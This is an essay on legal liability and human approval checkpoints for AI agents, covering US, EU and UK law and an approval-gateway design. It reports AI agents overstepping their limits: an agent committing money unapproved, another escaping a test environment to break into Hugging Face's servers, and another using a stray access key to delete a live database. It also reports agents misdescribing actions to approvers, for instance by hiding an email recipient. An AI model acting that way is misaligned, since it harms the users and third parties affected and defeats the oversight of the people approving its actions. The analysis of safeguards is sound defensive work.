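In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using a reference book. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It contrasted the book with aircraft navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. By that reasoning, product liability is more likely to cover an agent that deletes the wrong files than a chatbot that gives bad advice.

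The comparison is not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a companion chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The state of Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, pleading both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

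### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Bad advice can still lead to liability under other rules. The best-known chatbot example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a passenger could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

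Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

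The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Moffatt, rather than the chatbot, chose and paid for the flights, so a human decision came between the chatbot's statement and the loss. This did not help Air Canada, because a misrepresentation claim normally requires that someone acted on the statement. The airline would have had a better defence if the chatbot had clearly warned Moffatt to confirm the policy before booking.

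The decision carries little weight as a precedent. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on. But one would expect the same result if an employee had given the wrong answer.

### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules are harder to apply to software because they depend on what someone intended or knew. An American politician who sues for defamation, for instance, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invents the statement, perhaps nobody had either state of mind.

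Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could avoid liability by using AI programs, because the programs lack intentions. Where a rule requires an intention, they propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they propose asking instead whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

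One proposed principle is that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. For example, a company that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

The law often considers what people actually thought in order to protect their freedom. For example, people might not speak about a politician if an honest mistake could ruin them. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

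One view compares a model that makes up crimes by a real person to a defective product, not a careless journalist. On this view, its designers should choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test the system and keep updating it. They should also warn users, but a warning does not excuse a bad design. A person who publishes the output has a separate duty to take reasonable steps to check it, so the designer would still owe a duty of care even when a human approves the text.

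The argument about freedom is not entirely convincing, because companies fear lawsuits. A provider liable for every careless statement about a politician might make its model refuse to discuss politicians, and the public would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of listeners but do not think those interests justify a different standard.

As an alternative, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional under particular legal rules, after weighing several factors, without making the system a legal person. The choice between these approaches matters little in an ordinary negligence case, because the victim does not have to prove intent.

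### Fault in a shared plan

When a user and a provider were both careless, an objective standard does not determine how to divide the loss between them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing it by examining how the user and the agent arrived at the harmful step. The main evidence would be a log of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals.

The framework, published in June, distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In "pure tool use", the person controls each step, and ordinary product rules apply. In "collaborative planning", the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the system recommends a plan and the person carries it out. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao applies the framework to four cases drawn from news reports and litigation:

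| Case | What reportedly happened | Who should bear the loss, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. | The provider may be liable if the agent could commit money without a spending cap or confirmation. The user shares the fault if he knowingly gave it that power. |
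| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. | The lawyers, if the system told them to verify its citations. The provider may be liable if the system presented them as real. |
| Companion chatbot | A chatbot gradually began encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, although nobody had asked it to. | The provider, even without proof of carelessness. |
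| Attack on a programmer | A coding agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had not reviewed the post. | The operator, depending on how much freedom he gave the agent and which warning signs he ignored. The provider may also be liable if the design allowed such posts without review. |

Yao analyzes the Davos case by analogy with independent contractors. An employer who controls how its employees work is generally liable for harm they cause on the job, but a customer who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The man in the Davos case specified only a result, so responsibility for the agent's methods would shift towards the company that built or deployed it.

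The framework ends with a proposed duty of care for providers, the "Reasonable Agent" standard. It has four parts:

1. Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties or has significant financial or legal consequences, the agent must describe it and get the user's confirmation.
2. When the agent recommends something important, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During a long task, it must check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
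4. The provider or the business deploying the agent must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

A court could apply this standard without understanding how a language model works, since it can see whether a product asks for confirmation before spending money. The comparison with contractors is weaker, because a victim can sue a human contractor but not a program. It also seems to reward users for paying less attention, because the less they control the agent's methods, the less liable they are for them. This conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's principle that using AI should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Yao partly avoids the problem by increasing the user's share of the fault if they knowingly gave the agent broad powers.

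Yao would also free the user from liability for autonomous drift by comparing it to an employee's "frolic". DeMott's objection about private purposes applies to that comparison. A user who carelessly leaves a faulty machine running near other people is normally still responsible for that carelessness, whatever the machine does. No court has yet applied Yao's framework.

### When a person approves the harmful action

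The law on prescription drugs shows how an informed person's decision can protect a manufacturer. A drug company can generally meet its duty to warn patients by giving adequate warnings to the doctors who prescribe the drug. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court applied this rule even though the patient had watched a video from the company.

A software provider could make a similar argument if a trained reviewer received a clear warning and approved the action anyway. But the rule assumes that the doctor understands the risk and has a real choice. An office worker who approves dozens of technical commands every day may lack the necessary knowledge and time.

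*Operational Agency* considers agents that start further agents which the user cannot observe. If the provider's design hides these agents' actions from the user, the user's failure to stop them cannot be a superseding cause, because the design made that failure foreseeable. A user's deliberately malicious instruction, however, might be a superseding cause, though a provider whose tool was too easy to abuse could still bear part of the loss.

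A common objection to relying on human approval is that the approver may be blamed for something they could not control. The approver's name is in the log, while the decisions that made the action dangerous may have been spread over several teams at the provider. After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors likewise charged the safety driver, the person closest to the harm. In a civil case, the approver's employer will usually have to pay, but the approver might still lose their job. It would be fairer to judge approvers by what they could see, understand and stop.

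Providers may also add approval prompts to shift blame. Prompts are easy to add, and if every approval moved liability to the user, providers would have a reason to ask for approval of everything. Users would then probably start approving requests without reading them, and the prompts would make the agent less safe.

Courts can still hold a provider liable after a user approves an agent's action. The user's click is unlikely to be a superseding cause if the provider should have expected users to click through the prompt. Yao would count a user's decision to relax the controls only if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A general setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a provider whose agent then invented damaging claims about someone.

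Yao also warns that the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs. Yao would treat inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to users as well as providers.

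The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The victim must still prove negligence or another ground of liability.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text expressly preserves those arguments, which largely resolves the objection. The California Legislature called the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence it banned.

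AB 316 may have the unintended effect of making records of human approval more useful to providers. A provider can no longer blame the autonomous software, but it can blame the person who approved the software's action, because the law still lets it present evidence of other people's fault.

In some cases, nobody approved the agent's action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). The state alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper oversight, and likens its behaviour to a public nuisance. OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that other major AI companies also face. If AB 316 applies, OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents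 acted on their own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly classes software as a product, which avoids the American debate on that question. The directive applies, through national law, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

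A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can continue to learn after its release.

Victims may find it hard to show what went wrong inside an AI system, so the directive makes it easier for them to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove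 any of these presumptions.

Under Article 13, the effect of approval depends on who gave it. Suppose a hospital's software agent proposes a dangerous dose of a drug, a nurse approves it, and a patient is injured. If the software was defective, the provider cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. Now suppose a consumer's agent proposes to delete her family photos, and she approves without reading the request. A court may reduce or refuse her compensation because she was at fault.

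Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. This covers the family photos but not a company's customer database. The directive also does not cover money that an agent wastes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with injuries, for which a company will be liable if it sells an agent under its own brand. The article reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

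The European Commission proposed a second law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, claims outside the new directive depend mostly on national law.

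### What supplier contracts do with the loss

A business that has to compensate a victim will often want its AI provider to contribute, but it may recover very little, as Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Providers typically supply their software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or reliable. Their contracts often exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid.

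Many contracts include an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders. But it usually covers only intellectual property claims, not claims over an agent's mistaken orders or misleading messages. The customer may have to bear the loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Clifford Chance gives the example of an agent deleting a database, which causes a loss that these terms often exclude.

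Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, a broader indemnity and access to the agent's logs. A small business that buys a standard subscription usually cannot, so its best protection is to limit what the agent can do.

These terms normally bind only the companies that agreed to them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes a law firm's warning that they "do not bind consumers or regulators". Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

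### A deleted database, without approval

In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The deletion took nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*).

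Suppose something similar happens at a small IT firm in California that looks after a car rental company's booking database. The firm pays $3,000 a year for a coding agent and tells it to clear out some old test files. The agent deletes the client's live database instead. There is no usable backup, and the client loses $200,000. Nobody approved the deletion, because the firm had let the agent run unattended.

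The client has a strong claim against the IT firm for breach of contract and probably for negligence. The firm gave the agent access to live data without a reliable backup, and after cases like PocketOS it would struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. AB 316 prevents it from arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

A claim against the provider is harder, because the client has no contract with it. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties without a contract, and they have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The client may therefore recover everything from the IT firm. If the firm then claims against the provider, the standard terms would exclude lost data or cap the claim at $3,000, leaving the firm with a loss of at least $197,000.

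### The same database, with approval

Now suppose an engineer at the IT firm approves the deletion. The agent identifies the client's live database in its request and warns that the deletion can't be undone, but the engineer clicks "yes" without reading the request. The client's claim against the firm becomes even stronger, because an employee's carelessness is easy to prove. The provider also has a much better defence, because its agent clearly warned someone who could have stopped the deletion.

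If the request shows only "Run cleanup command?" and a long code, the approval proves much less. The engineer could not tell what the agent was about to delete, so the provider's design is partly to blame. But the client can still recover from the IT firm, which chose the tool and gave it access.

Suppose the client can sue both companies, and a jury finds the IT firm 75% responsible and the provider 25%. In California, each would generally be liable to the client for the whole financial loss. If the firm paid all $200,000, it would want $50,000 back from the provider, but the $3,000 cap might prevent this. Who finally pays could then depend more on the contract than on the quality of the approval request.

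The result changes most if the client's own employee approves the deletion. If the approval request was clear and the jury finds the client 40% responsible, the client would recover at most $120,000 on a negligence claim. If the request showed only the long code, the jury should assign the client a much smaller share of the responsibility, or none.

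## When does the law treat a machine's recommendation as the decision?

In the database example, the quality of the engineer's approval affected who would pay for the loss. Data-protection law restricts which decisions about people a company may leave entirely to a machine, so the quality of a human review can matter even if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the cartridge company is based in Germany and also uses a software agent to screen job applications. The agent scores each application and proposes to invite or reject the applicant. An employee approves or refuses each proposal. If the employee approves nearly everything without looking, the law may treat the software's proposals as the decisions.

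### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers a decision that meets three conditions:

- It concerns an individual.
- It is based "solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work.
- It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

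The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. The recruiting company would struggle to show that automated rejections were necessary if its staff could reasonably read the applications themselves.

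In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking this rule by automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Uber has appealed. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The appeal may therefore depend partly on what Uber's human reviewers did.

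The present article 22 of the GDPR remains in force because the EU is still negotiating changes to the regulation. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay their debts. It calculates a score by comparing each person with others who have similar characteristics. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether such a score could itself be a decision in a case that arose as follows:

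1. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan.
2. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.
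3. OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020.
4. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The score was clearly a product of automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low, so the score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, and played a "determining role" in the bank's choice.

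The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law. Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank generally would not have it to give. Companies could then avoid article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

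The ruling still allows credit scores, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions when lenders rely on its scores this heavily. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The case went back to that court to decide the point, according to the law firm Michalsons.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's statement that the bank relied strongly on the score. The CJEU did not examine how any loan officer worked. In another case, the complainant and the company may disagree about how strongly the company relied on the score.

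### From a credit score to an agent's proposal

By the same reasoning, a software agent's proposal can be a decision under article 22 if the agent produced it by evaluating a person's data, the outcome significantly affects that person, and the proposal largely determines the outcome. The proposal can still be a decision if it is called a recommendation or if an employee clicks to approve it.

However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies. The recruiting company both runs the agent and employs the reviewer, so a rejected applicant can ask one company for the whole explanation. A court might therefore see less need to treat the agent's proposal as a separate decision. It could instead ask whether the company's decision to reject the applicant was based "solely" on automated processing. Both approaches require evidence of how much the reviewer's choice depended on the agent.

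Under the CJEU's reasoning, the legal position of a company that sells scores can also depend on what its customers do. When SCHUFA calculates a score, it can know only how lenders usually respond, not what a particular loan officer will do. If lenders stop reading loan applications and start following the scores, SCHUFA's legal position could change without any change to its software.

### Accepting 99 proposals, or 70

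Suppose the agent proposes to reject 100 applicants. One reviewer sees a list of names and scores, spends a few seconds on each, and approves 99 of the rejections. A second reviewer opens every application, compares it with the job requirements, and approves 70 of the rejections.

The first reviewer's rejections probably count as solely automated. Like the bank in the SCHUFA case, this reviewer follows an unfavourable result almost every time, and there is little sign that anyone considered the applicants. The company would need an exception under article 22 for those rejections. Reversing one does not help the other 99 applicants, since each has a separate right under the article.

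The second reviewer's rejections probably fall outside article 22, because the reviewer had the information needed to disagree with the agent and did so 30 times. The agent influenced the other 70 decisions, but the article does not forbid influence.

The CJEU did not set a percentage, and the acceptance rate alone could mislead a court. If a job legally requires a driving licence and the agent proposes to reject only people who lack one, a careful reviewer might agree 99 times out of 100. A reviewer who reversed 30 of 100 rejections at random would have a lower acceptance rate, despite not having reviewed any of them.

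It also matters which proposals the rate includes. Suppose the agent proposes 100 invitations and 100 rejections, and the reviewer refuses 60 of the invitations but none of the rejections. The overall acceptance rate is 70%, even though the reviewer accepted every rejection. A court should consider the rate for unfavourable proposals separately. It should also ask whether the agent removed anyone before the review. If 1,000 people applied and the agent passed 100 to the reviewer, the other 900 received no human review.

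Several other facts would help a court decide whether the review was real:

- whether the reviewer saw the application itself or only the agent's score and summary
- how many cases the reviewer had to handle in a day
- whether the reviewer understood what the agent measures and where it tends to go wrong
- whether the reviewer could reject a proposal without a manager's permission or fear of a penalty
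- whether the review took place before the applicant received the rejection
- whether the reviewer recorded reasons, including reasons for agreeing

In 2019, when the UK still applied the EU's rules, the UK regulator took the view that a decision may be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

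The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully, so records of human review are important. Without them, a reviewer who carefully checks 99 of a machine's recommendations and agrees with them all may be hard to distinguish from one who approves them without checking.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own copy of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 in that copy with articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

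Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

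- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or merely entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example, an attendance system flags an employee for repeated lateness. The HR manager's involvement is meaningful if the manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

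The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a manager sees candidates marked red, amber or green, along with their answers. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It contrasts this manager with a recruiter who reads every candidate's scores and answers and can also consult their CVs. By the same reasoning, the ICO would almost certainly consider the 100 rejections solely automated if the reviewer was careless, but not if the reviewer was careful.

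UK law differs more from EU law in what it requires once a machine's recommendation counts as the decision. The ICO describes the change as moving from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British employer can generally let software reject applicants if the employer tells them about the decisions and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The employer also cannot base any of these automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data.

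This gives British employers less reason to pretend that a person makes the decisions. The company with the careless reviewer could admit that its software makes them and offer the safeguards. But rejected applicants have to challenge the result themselves, and many who never hear back from an employer will not bother.

EPIC argues that the ICO's guidance is too narrow because it could leave out cases in which a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. The ICO's treatment of the red candidates answers much of this objection. But the safeguards depend on the employer admitting that its review is not meaningful, and the ICO found that most employers believed their reviews were meaningful.

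The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not final. The regulator's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists it as forthcoming. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a decision that a person has genuinely reviewed. The EU AI Act instead requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not a person approves each result. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer").

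Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
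- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

A recruitment agent that showed reviewers only a name, a score and an "approve" button would probably breach this duty, because reviewers could not interpret the score or notice a mistake. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, but for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

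Article 26 requires the deployer, here the recruiting company, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Assigning oversight to an untrained employee with 500 applications to review in a morning would probably breach article 26, even if the provider had designed the screen well.

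One group of high-risk systems is AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The other is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act, a recruitment agent that scores job applicants is high-risk even if its provider says it only makes recommendations. The act exempts some systems in Annex III that do not materially influence a decision, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it does not apply to an agent that scores applicants.

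These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
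|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before the relevant date generally stays outside these duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is meant for public authorities, the provider and the authority using it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Providers update AI agents often, so companies may well disagree with regulators about which updates are significant. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit some requirements, including article 14, where product-safety law already gives equal protection.

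Until December 2027, then, the German company's main constraint is article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to its rejections today.

### Why most purchases fall outside these rules

A software agent that orders printer cartridges compares goods, prices and suppliers. It does not evaluate a person, and the buyer is a company, which has no rights under article 22. The company may still want a manager to approve large orders, but data-protection law does not require that approval.

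A consumer's purchase is slightly less clear. When an agent buys shoes for a user, the sale creates a duty to pay, which is a legal effect in the ordinary sense. But the agent is choosing shoes at her request, not judging whether she deserves credit or a job. If it uses her past purchases to guess her taste, it resembles the ICO's example of a video service that recommends programmes. The ICO accepts that such a recommendation is a solely automated decision based on profiling, but considers it unlikely to have a significant effect. The case would be stronger if the purchase left her unable to pay her rent, because the ICO says that effects on a person's finances can make a decision significant.

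Simple spending limits usually fall outside the rules too. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, does not make a decision of its own. A filter that blocks every order above $5,000 works the same way.

Shopping is not among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. One way AI in a regulated product becomes high-risk is by being a safety component, but the 2026 amendments clarify that AI intended solely for convenience or user assistance does not count as one.

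Other data-protection duties still apply if the agent handles names, addresses or payment details. The ICO has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

A purchase can also involve a decision about a person that falls under article 22. If the user's agent asks to pay for the shoes in instalments and the lender's software refuses after checking her credit history, article 22 may cover the refusal even though it doesn't cover the agent's choice of shoes. It could also apply if the cartridge company's agent scored self-employed electricians on their personal records and stopped giving work to those with low scores. A manager who approved the agent's list without reading it would be in much the same position as the careless recruiter.

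## How should a human approval checkpoint be designed?

Data-protection law does not require a manager to approve cartridge orders, so the company can decide when its purchasing agent must wait for a person, what that person sees and what their approval allows the agent to do. These choices affect how many bad orders the company prevents and what an approval proves in a later dispute.

### Ending (f): the summary without a quantity

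In ending (f), a manager approved a summary of the order that left out the quantity. Suppose the summary read "Printer cartridges, $50 each, usual supplier". The manager knew that the company wanted 100 cartridges for at most $5,000, and $50 each fit that budget, so nothing looked wrong. The agent then sent the order for 1,000.

The company probably still has to pay a seller that received an ordinary order, never saw the summary and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

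The missing quantity matters more if the seller knew about the $5,000 limit and argues that the manager's approval raised it. The company can answer that the manager agreed to buy cartridges at $50 each, not to buy 1,000 of them. Agency law supports this answer by analogy, since a principal who ratifies an act must know the material facts, and quantity is among the most material facts about an order. The company could also use the summary as evidence in a claim against the provider, if their contract allows one.

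The answer would be much weaker if the summary had included the total price of $50,000, because the manager could then have noticed the error even without the quantity.

### What an approval has to cover

An approval is good evidence of consent to an order only if it settles these points:

- **Content:** the goods, the quantity and any unusual terms, such as a promise to keep the offer open for 30 days
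- **Recipient:** the seller that will receive the order
- **Amount:** the total price, including delivery and fees
- **Time limit:** the date after which the agent must ask again, because the company's needs may have changed
- **Version:** the exact draft that the agent may send, so that a later draft needs its own approval

European payment rules already require something similar. A code used to authorise a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

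The approval must also come from the right person. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from a two-week security study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. It received two, but both came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

Approving an exact order can be inconvenient because the manager has to approve it again if the seller's price changes by a dollar. The manager could instead approve "100 cartridges from this seller, for at most $5,000 in total, by Friday". This approval covers small changes in price but not an order for 1,000 cartridges.

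### Effect binding and a trusted display

Kodathala and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They argue that an approval protects the user only if the agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that the system carries out. They call the second requirement "effect binding". Their test system would handle the cartridge order like this:

1. The agent submits its draft order to a gateway, a separate program on a computer that the agent does not control.
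2. The gateway converts the order into a standard description that includes every detail. From this it computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway checks the company's policy, which tells it to allow the order, refuse it or ask a person.
4. If it has to ask, the gateway builds the approval screen from its own description of the order and displays it on the manager's phone. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box labelled as untrusted.
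5. The manager approves the order with a passkey, a digital key on the phone, which signs a message tied to the digest.
6. The gateway carries out its stored copy of the order once. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses them.

In ending (f), the trusted display in step 4 would have shown the quantity, because the gateway takes the details from the order, not the agent's summary. Step 6 addresses a different problem, where the manager approves 100 cartridges and the agent then changes the order to 1,000.

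In simulations of four kinds of misuse after approval, every attempt succeeded when the approval did not name the action, and none succeeded against the full system.

The test of the display used 609 cases in which an agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. A simulated approver let 54% of the harmful actions through when it saw the agent's description, but only 3% when it saw the trusted display. This approver compared the screen with the user's task without error, which no person would do.

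Fifteen language models also acted as approvers, and they caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted display. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added another recipient without mentioning it, much as the summary in ending (f) left out the quantity. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted display.

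The models also refused 16% of harmless actions on the trusted display, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text instead of a real report. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

These tests had no human participants, so they do not show how well a manager would use the display. When the researchers simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, the trusted display helped only after they removed the agent's explanation. The language models did not have this problem. Until someone tests real managers, it seems safer to hide the explanation unless the manager asks for it.

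The separate phone made no measurable difference either, though the tests never covered an attacker who controlled the computer displaying the approval screen. A phone may still be worthwhile because it might protect against such an attacker and because its signature gives the company a record that outsiders can verify.

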